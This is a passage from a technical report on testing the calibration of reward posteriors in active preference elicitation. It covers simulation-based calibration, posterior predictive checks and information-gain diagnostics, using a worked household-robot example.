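Active questioning doesn't affect this argument, because the selection probabilities cancel from the posterior. The argument also holds if the system stops early, as long as the decision to stop depends only on the answers so far. Each annotator contributes one rank per test quantity, so the correlation between one person's answers, which spoiled the test on 100 copies of question B, isn't a problem here. The tester can also record ranks at several points in the same runs, such as after 10, 30 and 60 questions, to see when a fault develops.

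The synthetic annotator has to use exactly the response model that the learner assumes, including any changes to the model between questions. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, for example, the robot sets $\beta$ separately for each question to encode which features it expects the person to attend to, so the simulation has to use the same $\beta$ for each question.

Successive MCMC draws are correlated, which produces false spikes at the lowest and highest ranks. Talts and colleagues therefore keep only some of the draws, for example every tenth, depending on how strong the correlation is. An ensemble of five networks gives only five draws and six possible ranks, so the test is coarse.

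### Reading the rank histogram

The shape of the rank histogram shows what is wrong with the approximate posterior. If the posterior is too narrow, the known reward often falls outside the range of the draws, and the ranks pile up at both ends in a ∪ shape. If the posterior is too wide, the known reward usually ranks near the middle, which gives a ∩ shape. If the posterior is biased towards low values, the known reward ranks too high, and the ranks pile up on the right.

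The size of these effects is easy to work out when the exact and approximate posteriors of the test quantity are both normal distributions:

| Approximate posterior | Lowest tenth of ranks | Middle eight tenths | Highest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Half the correct width | 26% | 48% | 26% |
| Twice the correct width | 0.5% | 99% | 0.5% |
| One standard deviation too low | 1% | 60% | 39% |

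Suppose a tester makes 200 runs with 99 draws each and sorts the ranks into ten bins. This gives an average of 20 ranks per bin, the number Talts and colleagues recommend. If the posterior is calibrated, a bin should hold between 10 and 32 ranks 99% of the time. A posterior half the correct width would put about 52 in each end bin, far above that range. One that was 20% too narrow would put about 31 in each, just inside the range, although their total of 61, compared with an expected 40, would still look suspicious. For small faults like this, a plot of the ranks' cumulative distribution minus the straight line expected under uniformity is easier to read than a histogram.

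Talts and colleagues used simulation-based calibration to test several popular approximations. Variational inference fits a simple distribution to the posterior by optimisation, and one automatic version badly misjudged the slope of an ordinary linear regression. INLA, a fast method based on Laplace approximations, did much better on a map of HIV prevalence in Kenya. Its histogram from 1,000 runs looked fine, and only the cumulative plot showed a slight excess of low ranks. Talts and colleagues attribute this bias to yes-or-no data in which "yes" is rare, because such data carry little information and make the Laplace approximation less accurate. Comparisons also have two possible answers, so a reward posterior that uses the Laplace approximation may have the same problem when an annotator's answers are nearly all predictable.

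A less demanding summary is how often the posterior's 50% intervals contain the known value, which the blog post *Simulation-based calibration* suggests for variational inference. But summaries can miss faults. *Generative Modeling* (2025) applied SBC to a neural approximation for an Ebola model, with 2,000 simulated epidemics and 500 draws for each. The average rank was close to the ideal 250 for every parameter, and the intervals had roughly the right coverage. A test of the full rank distribution still rejected uniformity for at least three of the parameters.

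### Which quantities to rank

Most users of SBC have ranked the model's parameters one at a time. This is nearly pointless for a neural reward function, because swapping two hidden units changes the parameters but leaves every reward the same. It is better to rank the difference in reward between two fixed options, $f(r) = r(a) - r(b)$, because the response model and later decisions depend on this difference.

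Ranking reward differences also reveals faults that ranking each reward separately can miss. Suppose that under the exact posterior $r(a)$ and $r(b)$ each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Such strong correlations are common with comparison data, which provide evidence about the differences between rewards but not their levels. The standard deviation of the difference is then $\sqrt{2 - 1.8} \approx 0.45$. A variational method that treats the two rewards as independent could match each reward's marginal distribution exactly but give their difference a standard deviation of 1.41, about three times too large. The ranks of $r(a)$ and $r(b)$ would then be uniform, while the rank histogram for their difference would have a steep ∩ shape.

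Even reward differences can't expose an inference that ignores the answers altogether. If the approximate posterior is simply the prior, the known reward and all the draws come from the same distribution, so their ranks are uniform. Many researchers took this to be a built-in limit of SBC. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, showed that it disappears if the test quantity depends on the answers as well as on the reward. Their main recommendation is the joint log-likelihood,

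$$f(r, D_t) = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log P(y_i \mid Q_i, r)$$

which measures how well a reward function accounts for all the answers in the run. The known reward produced those answers, so it tends to explain them better than a random draw from the prior does.

The household robot shows the effect after a single question. Suppose it asks question A but ignores the answer, so the tester's one draw per run comes from the prior. If the robot had updated correctly, the known reward would beat the draw half the time, counting a tie as half a win. But the answer matches the known reward's prediction 90% of the time and the draw's prediction only 50% of the time. The known reward therefore wins 45% of runs, loses 5% and ties in the other 50%, for a total of 70%. Any quantity that doesn't use the answer would give exactly 50%.

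In experiments with normally distributed data, Modrák and colleagues needed only a handful of simulations to detect a posterior equal to the prior by ranking the joint log-likelihood. They needed about 20 when the posterior ignored one of three data points. When it ignored one of twenty, the discrepancy was still small after 1,000 simulations, although ranking the likelihood of the ignored point alone revealed the fault fairly quickly. A tester who suspects that updates are losing answers should therefore also rank the likelihood of individual answers, starting with the newest.

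They also proved that any error in the posterior will make SBC fail for some quantity that depends on the data. The quantity in their proof is the ratio of the exact posterior density to the approximate one, which can't be computed without the exact posterior. The joint log-likelihood is a practical substitute, but it can be slow to reveal some errors. In one of their case studies, the ranks of a parameter revealed a mistake in the code for the prior much sooner. But each extra quantity adds a chance of a false alarm. A reasonable set for an elicitation system would be the joint log-likelihood and a few reward differences that matter to later decisions.

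When a test quantity has only a few possible values, as in the robot example, posterior draws often give the same value as the known reward. Modrák and colleagues choose the rank at random from the tied positions, which keeps the ranks uniform when the posterior is exact.

Uniform ranks, like calibrated forecasts, don't show that the system has learned much. In *Simulations in Statistical Workflows*, Bürkner, Schmitt and Radev (2025) recommend also measuring how narrow the posteriors are, and choosing the method with the narrowest posteriors among those that pass the rank test. For elicitation, the tester could average the entropy of the final posterior over the same runs.

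### The cost of a test

Running 200 synthetic annotators through 60 questions each requires 12,000 posterior updates. At one second per update, that takes 3 hours and 20 minutes of computing. At one minute per update, it takes 200 hours, or about four hours on 50 processors. If the posterior is an ensemble of five networks that retrain after every answer, the plan requires 60,000 training runs. Scoring the candidate questions takes additional computing time.

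Ordinary SBC needs one posterior per simulated dataset, but an active system needs 60 because each question depends on the previous posterior. A tester could save most of the work by simulating random questions and fitting the posterior once at the end, but that would test the approximation on different data from what the active system collects. It would also miss errors that build up from one update to the next, as they can in a Kalman filter.

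The annotators are independent, so their runs can go in parallel. Taking fewer draws saves little computation, since checking that MCMC has converged already typically takes the equivalent of about 100 independent draws. Modrák and colleagues expect the best sensitivity for a given amount of computation when the numbers of runs and draws are of the same order, as they are with 200 runs of 99 draws each.

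Amortised inference greatly reduces the computation SBC needs, because a neural network trained in advance on simulated data can turn any new dataset into a posterior almost immediately. *OneFlowSBI* (2026) tested one such network per task, using 1,000 simulated datasets with 399 draws each. Calibration was good on most tasks, but the posterior was clearly overconfident on one where the network also had to model 92 coordinates of irrelevant noise. *Amortized Probabilistic Conditioning for Optimization, Simulation and Inference* (2024) also ran SBC with randomly generated priors, because its network can accept a different prior each time it runs. An elicitation system that starts from a different prior for each group of users would need the same test.

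### Prior SBC on the household robot

To test the household robot, the tester draws annotators from the original prior, so 20% of them want quiet. The tester starts each simulated robot with the set of samples that lacks Quiet.

A good test quantity is the reward of the left movement in question B minus the reward of the right one. This is 2.2 under Speed and Smoothness and −2.2 under Quiet. When the annotator wants quiet, the known difference is below every draw, so the rank is always zero. In the other 80% of runs, the known difference ties with every draw, and the rank is random. With 200 runs sorted into ten bins, the lowest bin should receive about $200 \times (0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.1) = 56$ ranks, and each of the others 16. The limits for a correct posterior are 10 and 32, so the count in the lowest bin makes the fault obvious.

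The joint log-likelihood would miss this error because the robot only ever asks question A. Whenever the annotator wants quiet, a draw of Smoothness explains the answers equally well. The robot's initial probability for Speed is also slightly wrong, but after one question this only makes the known reward beat a single draw 50.5% of the time instead of 50%. The likelihood can't expose an error that none of the questions test, so the tester has to choose some fixed pairs independently of the selection rule.

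The result also depends on whether the simulated robots are missing Quiet too. If each one takes five fresh samples from the prior, as a newly installed robot might, only a third of them will lack that hypothesis. The annotator will want quiet and the robot will lack the hypothesis in about 6.6% of runs, or 13 in 200. If all the other runs were calibrated, the lowest bin would hold about 32 ranks, right at the limit. With many more runs, this version would measure how often the method drops a hypothesis, but it wouldn't reveal whether the robot now working with a real person has dropped one.

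If a careless tester instead drew the annotators from the robot's own samples, no annotator would want quiet, and the test would always pass. Similarly, prior SBC draws its annotators from the prior, so it can't detect that the designer left a reward function out of the prior.

### Posterior SBC

Prior SBC averages over all the annotators the prior allows, including those unlike the real one. An approximation could be very inaccurate near the current posterior and still pass, because that region has little prior probability or because an opposite bias elsewhere cancels the error. It could also fail the check because of errors that occur only in regions the real answers have already ruled out.

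Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, solve this by treating the current posterior as the new prior. They draw a parameter value from the posterior given the real data, simulate new data from it, compute a second posterior from the real and simulated data together, and rank the first value among draws from the second posterior. Write $D$ for the real answers, $D'$ for the simulated ones, $r'$ for the reward that generates them and $r''$ for a draw from the second posterior. If all the computation is exact,

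$$p(r' \mid D)\,p(D' \mid r', D)\,p(r'' \mid D', D) = p(D' \mid D)\,p(r' \mid D', D)\,p(r'' \mid D', D)$$

The left side follows the order of the simulation. On the right side, $r'$ and $r''$ are interchangeable, so they have the same distribution given all the answers, and the ranks are uniform.

In their first case study, prior SBC missed a fault. The model describes 50 groups with five measurements each, and the researchers wrote it in two mathematically equivalent ways, centred and non-centred, which give an MCMC sampler differently shaped distributions to explore. Prior SBC with 500 runs found no noticeable problem with either version. They then ran posterior SBC, also with 500 runs, conditioning on a dataset in which the groups differed widely (standard deviation 1.96) and the measurements were precise (standard deviation 0.06). The centred version was well calibrated, but the non-centred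 one gave too little probability to high values of two parameters. When they swapped the two standard deviations, the centred version failed instead, often overestimating how much the groups differed. Ordinary MCMC warnings had also pointed to these problems, but did not show the direction or size of the bias.

The second case study, which fits a predator–prey model to the numbers of hare and lynx pelts collected between 1900 and 1920, had the opposite outcome. Prior SBC took 6.5 hours for 250 runs and found signs of miscalibration in the joint log-likelihood. Posterior SBC took 2.5 hours for 500 runs and found none. Many parameter values drawn from the prior produced unrealistic populations and difficult posteriors, but the pelt data had already made those values irrelevant.

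The third concerns amortised inference, which doesn't produce MCMC's usual warnings. Säilynoja and colleagues trained networks for two models of human decision-making and tested each on two real datasets. Both networks passed prior SBC. Under posterior SBC, one had minor problems on one dataset, and the other was very badly calibrated on both datasets for one parameter, the average time a person takes to encode what they see.

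### Posterior SBC in the middle of collection

An elicitation system can run posterior SBC whenever it pauses. Suppose it has 30 real answers and expects to ask 30 more questions:

1. Draw a reward function from the current approximate posterior.
2. Give it to a synthetic annotator, and let the real selection rule choose the next 20 questions.
3. Compute the posterior from the 30 real and 20 simulated answers together.
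4. Rank the drawn reward among draws from this new posterior.

With 200 repetitions, this takes 4,000 updates. The equality also holds for actively chosen data, for the same reason as in prior SBC, though Säilynoja and colleagues didn't use such data. They note that doubling the data may produce a posterior too unlike the original, so a block shorter than the real record is sensible. The test then covers the posteriors the system could plausibly reach next.

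The household robot passes this test. After three "right" answers to question A, it gives Smoothness a probability of 0.998, so nearly all the synthetic annotators want smoothness and none want quiet. The robot's updates are exact for a model without Quiet, so the equality holds and the ranks are uniform for every test quantity, however many times the tester repeats the simulation. The simulated robot still passes if the tester forces it to ask question B, because the synthetic annotators answer "left" 90% of the time, as it predicts.

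Säilynoja and colleagues anticipate faults of this kind but call it "very unlikely" that a biased inference would remain consistent as data accumulate. That is plausible for their own examples, in which the software recomputes the posterior from scratch for each simulated dataset and makes somewhat different errors each time. It is wrong when the system reweights a fixed set of samples after each answer, because that guarantees consistent bias. They do say that passing is necessary but not sufficient for trusting the inference, and the robot is a clear example of why it is not sufficient.

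Recomputing from scratch may not help if the method keeps making the same mistake. Suppose a posterior has two peaks and a Laplace approximation has found only one. The synthetic annotators are drawn from that peak, so their answers add evidence for it. If each new search also starts there, it will probably find the same peak, and the test will pass.

Posterior SBC can catch a dropped hypothesis if the new posterior starts from fresh samples. In the robot's case, a large fresh set reweighted by the three real answers would give Quiet a probability of 0.40. The synthetic annotators, who nearly all want smoothness, would therefore rank too high on the reward difference for question B. The simulated block should be short when checking for this fault, because answers from annotators who want smoothness are evidence against Quiet, and a long block of them weakens the signal. After just one simulated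 answer to B, the average probability of Quiet falls to 0.15.

### Synthetic answers and human answers

No published study seems to have run SBC on a reward posterior learned from questions the system chose itself. The closest is probably Helzner's *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which infers a decision maker's beliefs and utilities from choices, using a relative of the Bradley–Terry model that handles many options. The models pass SBC on their individual parameters, even though realistic amounts of data constrain the beliefs and utilities only weakly. The questions weren't chosen actively, and Helzner leaves designing more informative ones to future work.

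Researchers who do choose questions actively have used other checks. Zhou and Biyik sort predicted probabilities into ten bins and compare them with the answers. Bracher, Kühmichel and colleagues (2025), in *JADAI*, train one network to choose questions and another to compute the posterior. In one of their benchmarks, which is close to preference elicitation, a simulated person rates how much better one basket of goods is than another. They tested posterior quality on a different benchmark, locating two hidden signal sources, by measuring the distance to carefully computed MCMC samples. The distance was 0.07 for their own posterior and 3.64 for a rival method that can represent only mixtures of Gaussians, though the rival's designers had reported results only for the easier one-source problem. An adaptive system can evidently have a very poor posterior, so the lack of SBC results for preferences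 matters.

Some published simulations of annotators would need changes to be usable for SBC. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) simulates annotators with $\beta = 20$ while the learner assumes $\beta = 1$. This is a fair test of whether learning still works when the assumed reliability is wrong. In SBC, however, the mismatch could make the ranks non-uniform even if the learner computed its posterior exactly, and the tester might then blame the sampler.

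Neither form of SBC tests whether the response model describes how people actually answer. Talts and colleagues claim only that SBC checks the computation, and Modrák and colleagues say that it must be combined with checks on real data, such as posterior predictive checks. The system can pass both prior and posterior SBC even if the real annotator has stopped paying attention, because every synthetic annotator is still attentive. Posterior SBC uses the real answers only to decide which synthetic annotators to simulate.

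In some fields, researchers can run the same rank test on real cases whose true parameters they have measured. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) ran it on 1,000 held-out pairs of parameters and observations, and found that a posterior trained only on simulations produced non-uniform ranks. Nobody can measure a person's true reward function, so an elicitation system has to look for misspecification in the person's answers.

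## Posterior predictive checks on the answers already collected

A posterior predictive check looks for faults using the answers an annotator has already given. It simulates the session many times with reward functions drawn from the current posterior and compares the real answers with the simulated ones. If the real answers are very unusual among the simulated ones, something is wrong with the posterior or the response model. The check needs no extra questions, so a system can run it whenever it pauses.

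Guttman proposed the idea in 1967, and Rubin (1984), in *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*, gave it a formal Bayesian definition. The version most people use comes from Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*. For an elicitation system it has four steps:

1. Draw a reward function $r$ from the current posterior.
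2. Simulate a full set of answers $y^{\text{rep}}$ from the response model under $r$.
3. Compute a chosen statistic $T$, such as the number of times the annotator switched sides, on the simulated answers.
4. Repeat $M$ times, and see where the real value $T(y)$ falls among the simulated values.

The posterior predictive p-value is the share of simulations at least as extreme as the real answers. Counting the real answers as one of the set avoids a p-value of exactly zero:

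$$p = \frac{1 + \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\big[T(y^{\text{rep}}_m) \ge T(y)\big]}{M+1}$$

Gelman and colleagues recommend plotting the simulated values as well, since a p-value doesn't show how large a discrepancy is. They also let the statistic depend on the reward function. Each draw of $r$ then gives two numbers, one for the real answers and one for the simulated answers, and the p-value is the share of draws in which the simulated number is at least as large as the real one.

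In practice the draws come from the approximate posterior, so a failed check can mean a bad approximation, a wrong response model or a missing reward function. Telling these apart takes further tests.

### Statistics for comparisons

No standard set of statistics exists for preference data, but five follow naturally from what the response model assumes.

- Contradictions. An answer contradicts a reward function if the annotator chose the option with the lower reward. The obvious statistic is the share of answers that contradict the posterior mean. However, the real answers helped to determine that mean and the simulated ones didn't, so the real answers will look too good unless the tester recomputes the mean for every simulation. It is cheaper to count how many real and simulated answers contradict the same drawn $r$.
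- Agreement by predicted probability. Sort the answers by the probability of "left" under $r$, group them into bins, and subtract the average probability in each bin from the actual share of "left". Gelman, Goegebeur and colleagues (2000), in *Diagnostic checks for discrete data regression models using posterior predictive simulations*, found such binned residuals easy to interpret and sensitive to important failures. Plots of residuals on a hidden continuous scale behind the yes-or-no answers did not work well.
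- Intransitive triples. Count the cases where the annotator prefers $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$, and $c$ to $a$. Some will occur by chance. Under Bradley–Terry, three equally good options produce a cycle 25% of the time, while options spaced 2.2 apart in reward do so only 2% of the time. Many cycles among well-separated options suggest that the annotator judges different pairs by different qualities.
- Answers to repeated questions. If the annotator picks "left" with probability $p$, two answers to the same question should disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 18% at $p = 0.9$. More disagreement suggests carelessness. Less may mean that the annotator remembers the earlier answer, in which case the repeat carries less information than the update assumes.
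- Drift. Subtract the number of contradictions in the first half of the session from the number in the second half. A tired annotator, or one whose preferences are changing, should give a high value.

Active questioning affects how useful these checks are. It rarely includes all three comparisons in a triple, because the first two answers often make the third predictable. Later questions may also compare more closely matched options, so contradictions can become more frequent even when the annotator is perfectly attentive. The simulations have to reproduce that rise before the tester can treat drift as a fault.

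### A tired annotator

Suppose the household robot has the exact posterior over all three candidates and a fixed budget of 40 questions. The annotator wants quiet and follows the response model for the first 20 questions, then gets tired and guesses on half of the last 20. Guessing raises the rate of answers that contradict Quiet from 10% to 30%. In one plausible session, none of the first 20 answers contradict Quiet and six of the last 20 do.

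The robot asks A once, gets the answer "right", and asks B from then on. By the end it gives Quiet a probability above 0.999, so nearly every simulated annotator wants quiet and answers against that preference 10% of the time.

| Statistic | Real value | Average in simulations | Simulations at least as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictions in all 40 answers | 6 | 4 | 21% |
| Contradictions in the second half minus the first | 6 | 0 | 0.2% |

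A total of six errors looks ordinary for a 10% error rate, but it is very unusual for all six to fall in the same half. The robot has still identified the right reward function, but its response model now overstates how much each new answer reveals. If the annotator had got tired before the robot had learned much, the same overstatement could have led the robot to assign high probability to the wrong reward function.

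Gelman and colleagues advise choosing statistics that reflect the model's intended use, because nearly all models are wrong somewhere. A tester who ran only the first check in the table would have missed the problem.

### The same answers used twice

A posterior predictive check uses the same answers twice, first to fit the posterior and then to compare with simulations from it. As a result, its p-values cluster around 0.5 even when the model is right, whereas ordinary p-values would be uniform between 0 and 1. More seriously, they also tend to stay moderate when the model is wrong.

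In the extreme case, the posterior can match the statistic almost perfectly even if the annotator clicked at random. Suppose a system asks one question 50 times and uses the share of "left" answers as its statistic. A flexible reward model with a weak prior will fit any observed share, so the simulated shares will centre on the observed one and the p-value will be near 0.5.

Gelman and colleagues give an example with many parameters, as neural reward models have. Their linear model has 250 observations and 200 fitted parameters, and the smallest achievable sum of squared standardised errors is 80. Under the classical test, the expected value is 50 with a standard deviation of 10, so the fit is three standard deviations worse than expected. If the statistic is instead the error under each posterior draw, the reference distribution has a standard deviation of 30, and the same data are only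 one standard deviation from the expected value. Gelman and colleagues don't regard this loss of sensitivity as simply a mistake, because a misfit that is small compared with the uncertainty in 250 observations may not affect practical conclusions. But it matters for a system that has to decide whether to stop relying on its posterior.

One way to reduce the problem is to choose a statistic that the posterior can't adjust to. *Joint p-Values for Higher-Powered Bayesian Model Checking with Frequentist Guarantees* (2023) explains that the p-value is exactly uniform if the statistic has the same distribution for all parameter values, since the posterior then contains no information about it. Drift in the robot example comes close to this. Every candidate predicts a 10% error rate in both halves, so changing the candidate can't explain a difference between them.

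Another remedy is to predict each answer before it arrives. Vehtari and Gelman (2024), in *Posterior predictive checking*, do this with a historical experiment in which 30 dogs each had 25 chances to avoid a shock by jumping when a light came on. They fit the model to the first four trials and predict the fifth, then add the fifth to the data and predict the sixth, and so on. An elicitation system already computes such forecasts, since it uses the probability of each answer to choose the question. Scoring the forecasts as they accumulate leads to running tests, which belong in the discussion of predicted and realised information gain.

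Statisticians commonly predict each observation from all the others instead, as *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) describes. This is unsafe when questions are chosen using earlier answers, because later questions can reveal those answers. The robot with the exact posterior asks B second only if the first answer was "right". If a tester removes the first answer but keeps the answer to B, the usual formula will still give "left" a substantial probability, even though the choice of B has ruled it out.

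Splitting the answers at random has the same danger. Fitting the posterior to the first 20 answers and testing it on the next 20 is safe, provided the simulations keep applying the selection rule from that point. *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022) and *Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (2019) both recommend splitting in general. The 2019 paper proves that the resulting p-value is calibrated under certain assumptions. It also shows that, in one setting with unlimited data, the split check is certain to reject an incorrect model, while ordinary checks recalibrated to give uniform p-values still fail to reject it. The drawback is that the split check tests a posterior based on only half the answers, which is a serious limitation when there are only 40.

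*Asymptotically well-calibrated Bayesian p-value using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic* (2025) instead constructs a p-value whose distribution becomes uniform as data accumulate. Its statistic is designed for real-valued observations, so it doesn't apply directly to binary answers.

### How far to trust a small p-value

Using the answers twice usually makes the check too lenient, but occasionally makes it too strict. Xiao-Li Meng proved in 1994 that if the model is right, a posterior predictive p-value falls below $\alpha$ with probability at most $2\alpha$. Meng's proof assumed infinitely many simulations. *Monte Carlo testing* (Barber and Ramdas, 2026) extends the bound to any finite number, using the p-value formula given above.

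Under the model, the real and simulated answers are independent draws given the same reward function. If the tester knew that function, comparing the two sets of answers would give a valid p-value. The posterior predictive p-value averages these p-values over the posterior, and an average of valid p-values can be too small by at most a factor of two.

The tired annotator's p-value of 0.002 is therefore strong evidence against the model. If the model were right, a p-value that low would occur at most 0.4% of the time. With $M$ simulations, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(M+1)$, so the tester needs at least 499 simulations to get a value of 0.002.

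The bound assumes an exact posterior and a statistic chosen before looking at the answers. It also covers only one statistic, checked once. With five statistics and a threshold of 0.01 for each, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 10%. Gelman and colleagues see no need to correct for this, since they use p-values to describe several aspects of a model's fit and don't treat 5% as a cutoff. That is reasonable for a designer looking at plots. But a system that automatically pauses collection whenever a check fails needs a known false-alarm rate, so it should use a stricter threshold or run fewer checks.

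*Fisher's method* combines weak results from many annotators by multiplying independent p-values and comparing the product with what uniform values would give. *Posterior predictive p-values and the convex order* (2014) shows that with many posterior predictive p-values the product tends to be too large, so a fault shared by every annotator could go unnoticed.

### When a different answer would have changed the questions

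A posterior predictive check depends on the selection rule, even though the rule cancels out of the exact posterior. Yao (2024), in *Bayesian prediction and the likelihood principle*, illustrates the general point with a sequence in which each observation is centred on the average of the earlier ones. A tester can simulate new data while keeping the observed averages, or recompute the averages from the simulated data. The posterior is the same either way, but the checks can differ.

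The corresponding choice in elicitation is whether to simulate new answers to the questions the system already asked or to let the selection rule choose new questions in each simulation. Keeping the original questions takes much less computation, but it can make a good posterior fail the check.

Suppose a system repeats a question only after an answer to which it had assigned a 10% probability. EIG can produce this behaviour. If the robot gives Speed a probability of 0.9 and the annotator answers "right" on A, the probability falls to 0.5 and the value of asking A again rises from 0.21 bits to 0.53. An attentive annotator will usually give the expected answer the second time, so 90% of the repeated pairs will disagree. Simulations that keep the questions fixed repeat each question regardless of the first simulated answer, so only 18% of their pairs will disagree. If nine out of ten real pairs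 disagree, the simulations will match that about twice in a million runs, and the tester will wrongly conclude that the annotator is careless. Rerunning the selection rule in each simulation avoids this false alarm, because the simulated system then chooses which questions to repeat in the same way as the real one.

Gelman and colleagues allow a tester to hold some features of the data constant, such as the sample size, but their definition then requires the simulated answers to come from the distribution conditional on those features. For an active system, this means keeping only simulated answers that would have led the rule to ask the same questions. The robot's sequence of A followed by B requires "right" as its first answer, so fresh, unrestricted answers to A and B don't satisfy the definition. They also break the independence that the $2\alpha$ bound requires.

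Keeping the questions is exactly right in three situations:

- The designer fixed the questions in advance, or a random process unrelated to the answers chose them.
- The rule would have asked the same questions whatever the annotator said.
- The check predicts one answer at a time, given the real questions and answers before it.

It is often acceptable for totals too, such as the number of "left" answers minus the number expected under $r$. As in Dawid's theorem, the deviations average zero however the system chose the questions, so the total has the right mean and, on average, the right variance. This guarantee doesn't extend to statistics that depend on order or repetition. For the tired annotator, both methods give the same result even for drift, because Quiet predicts "right" with the same probability on A and B and the budget is fixed at 40.

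The dog experiment shows the same distinction. In one of Vehtari and Gelman's models, the chance of a shock depends only on the dog and the trial number, so they simulate all the trials at once. In another, the chance depends on what has already happened to the dog, so they simulate one trial at a time and feed each dog's simulated avoidances into the next prediction. They compare how often real and simulated dogs switched between shock and avoidance.

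For an elicitation system, a full rerun starts from the prior and repeats every part of the procedure that depends on the answers, including the stopping rule. This takes as much compute as prior SBC with the same number of runs. If that is too much, predicting one answer at a time is a better substitute than treating the questions as fixed.

### Why even odds hide errors

EIG favours questions whose answers are hard to predict, so the forecasts for many of the collected answers will be near 0.5. Errors in such forecasts are difficult to detect. If the true frequency differs from the forecast by ten percentage points, the difference reaches two standard errors after about 100 answers when the forecast is 0.5, 36 when it is 0.9, and four when it is 0.99.

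A single answer also gives little evidence against a forecast of 0.5, because the answer would favour even a model that predicted it with certainty by only a factor of 2. An answer that the system considered 1% likely can favour another model by a factor of 100, but an active system has little reason to ask a question when it is 99% sure of the answer.

Recomputing the probabilities at the end of the session can hide this weakness. Before the first question, the robot's exact posterior gave "right" on A a probability of 0.5. After three "right" answers, it gave 0.9, so a plot based on the final posterior would count that first answer as a confident prediction that succeeded. The tester should save the forecasts made before each answer and report how many fell in each probability range. If nearly all were between 0.4 and 0.6, a good result on the agreement statistic means little.

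### The robot without Quiet passes

The robot that dropped Quiet has asked A three times and heard "right" each time. Its posterior gives Smoothness a probability of 0.998, so a simulated annotator answers "right" to all three questions 73% of the time. The p-value for the number of "right" answers is 0.73, so the check passes.

The exact posterior also gives 0.73. Smoothness and Quiet make identical predictions about A, so the two posteriors differ only in the small probability they give to Speed. For any statistic based on these three answers, the probability of any result differs by less than 0.001 between the two posteriors. Contradictions, repeats and drift therefore can't distinguish the robot from one that computed the posterior correctly.

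None of the remedies helps, because this robot always asks A. Its one-step forecasts for A become accurate as it keeps asking, splitting the session produces two sets of answers to A, and rerunning the selection rule selects A again. When Gelman and colleagues obtained a p-value of 74% for a model of infant temperament, they noted that the result did not show whether the model was correct.

The check would work if the record contained answers to B, which would have to be collected outside the selection rule. Two "right" answers would be enough, because each remaining candidate gives that result a probability of only 0.01.

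## Predicted against realised information gain

When an active system picks a question, it computes the EIG, its prediction of how much the answer will change the posterior. Once the answer arrives, the system can measure how much the posterior actually changed. The two numbers will often differ on a single question, since EIG is an average over possible answers and the annotator gives only one. But over many questions, the total gain should be close to the total predicted if the posterior is exact, so a persistent gap suggests a fault. The comparison needs no extra answers and very little extra computation.

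### Three differences that should average zero

Realised information gain has two common definitions. One is the KL divergence from the old posterior to the new one, which measures how far the probabilities moved:

$$\text{KL}_t = \sum_r p(r \mid D_t)\,\log_2 \frac{p(r \mid D_t)}{p(r \mid D_{t-1})}$$

The information gained from an answer can be measured in two ways. One is the KL divergence of the new reward posterior from the old one, which is never negative. The other is the drop in entropy, which is negative if the answer leaves the system less certain than before. A third useful quantity, surprise, concerns the answer instead of the reward. It equals $-\log_2 P(y_t \mid Q_t, D_{t-1})$, which is 1 bit if the system had assigned that answer a probability of 0.5 and 3.3 bits if it had assigned 0.1.

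A tester can therefore keep running totals of three differences:

1. KL gain minus EIG
2. entropy drop minus EIG
3. surprise minus predictive entropy

All three average zero under an exact posterior. For the first, Bayes' rule says that the ratio of new to old probability for a reward function equals $P(y \mid r)/P(y)$, leaving the question and past data out of the notation. Averaging the KL gain over the possible answers then gives

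$$\sum_y P(y) \sum_r p(r \mid y)\,\log_2\frac{P(y \mid r)}{P(y)} = H(y) - \mathbb{E}_r\big[H(y \mid r)\big] = \text{EIG}$$

Bonilla and colleagues prove the same identity for their questions about causal graphs, which have three possible answers.

For the second, subtract the entropy drop from the KL gain. The entropy of the new posterior cancels, leaving

$$\text{KL}_t - \text{drop}_t = \sum_r \big[p(r \mid D_{t-1}) - p(r \mid D_t)\big]\,\log_2 p(r \mid D_{t-1})$$

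The logarithms are fixed before the answer arrives, and the bracket averages zero because an exact posterior, averaged over the possible answers, equals the current distribution. The entropy drop and the KL gain therefore have the same average. The third difference also averages zero, because predictive entropy is by definition the average surprise.

These averages hold however the system chose the question, as does the absence of drift, but only over the answers the model predicts. A particular annotator's answers can push the totals away from zero for a while even if the posterior is exact.

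### The first answer to question A

The robot without Quiet starts with probability 0.625 on Speed and 0.375 on Smoothness. For question A, its expected information gain (EIG) is 0.502 bits and its predictive entropy is 0.971 bits.

| Answer to A | Robot's forecast | KL gain | Entropy drop | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Left" | 0.6 | 0.387 | 0.617 | 0.737 |
| "Right" | 0.4 | 0.675 | 0.329 | 1.322 |
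| Average under the robot's forecast | | 0.502 | 0.502 | 0.971 |
| Average with this annotator | | 0.646 | 0.358 | 1.263 |

The annotator wants quiet and answers "right" 90% of the time. On average, the KL gain is 0.144 bits higher than predicted, and the entropy drop is 0.144 bits lower. The two differ because a "right" overturns the robot's leading hypothesis, which moves a lot of probability but reduces the robot's uncertainty only somewhat. Whether the answer seems more or less informative than predicted therefore depends on the measure, so it is worth recording both.

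A gap on one question proves little, because even the exact posterior can produce one. It gives "left" a probability of 0.5, so the surprise is 1 bit and the KL gain is 0.531 bits whichever answer arrives. The first and third differences are exactly zero. But with this annotator, the posterior's entropy falls by only 0.22 bits on average, a shortfall of 0.31 bits, which is more than twice the faulty robot's. The next question makes up some of this shortfall. After a "right", the exact system asks B, which has an EIG of 0.495 bits, and this annotator's answer reduces the entropy by 0.58 bits on average.

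### Belief movement and uncertainty reduction

Economists have a related test for people. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, ask whether a series of someone's stated probabilities could have come from Bayesian updating, without knowing what information the person received. For a belief $\pi$ in one of two possibilities, they define

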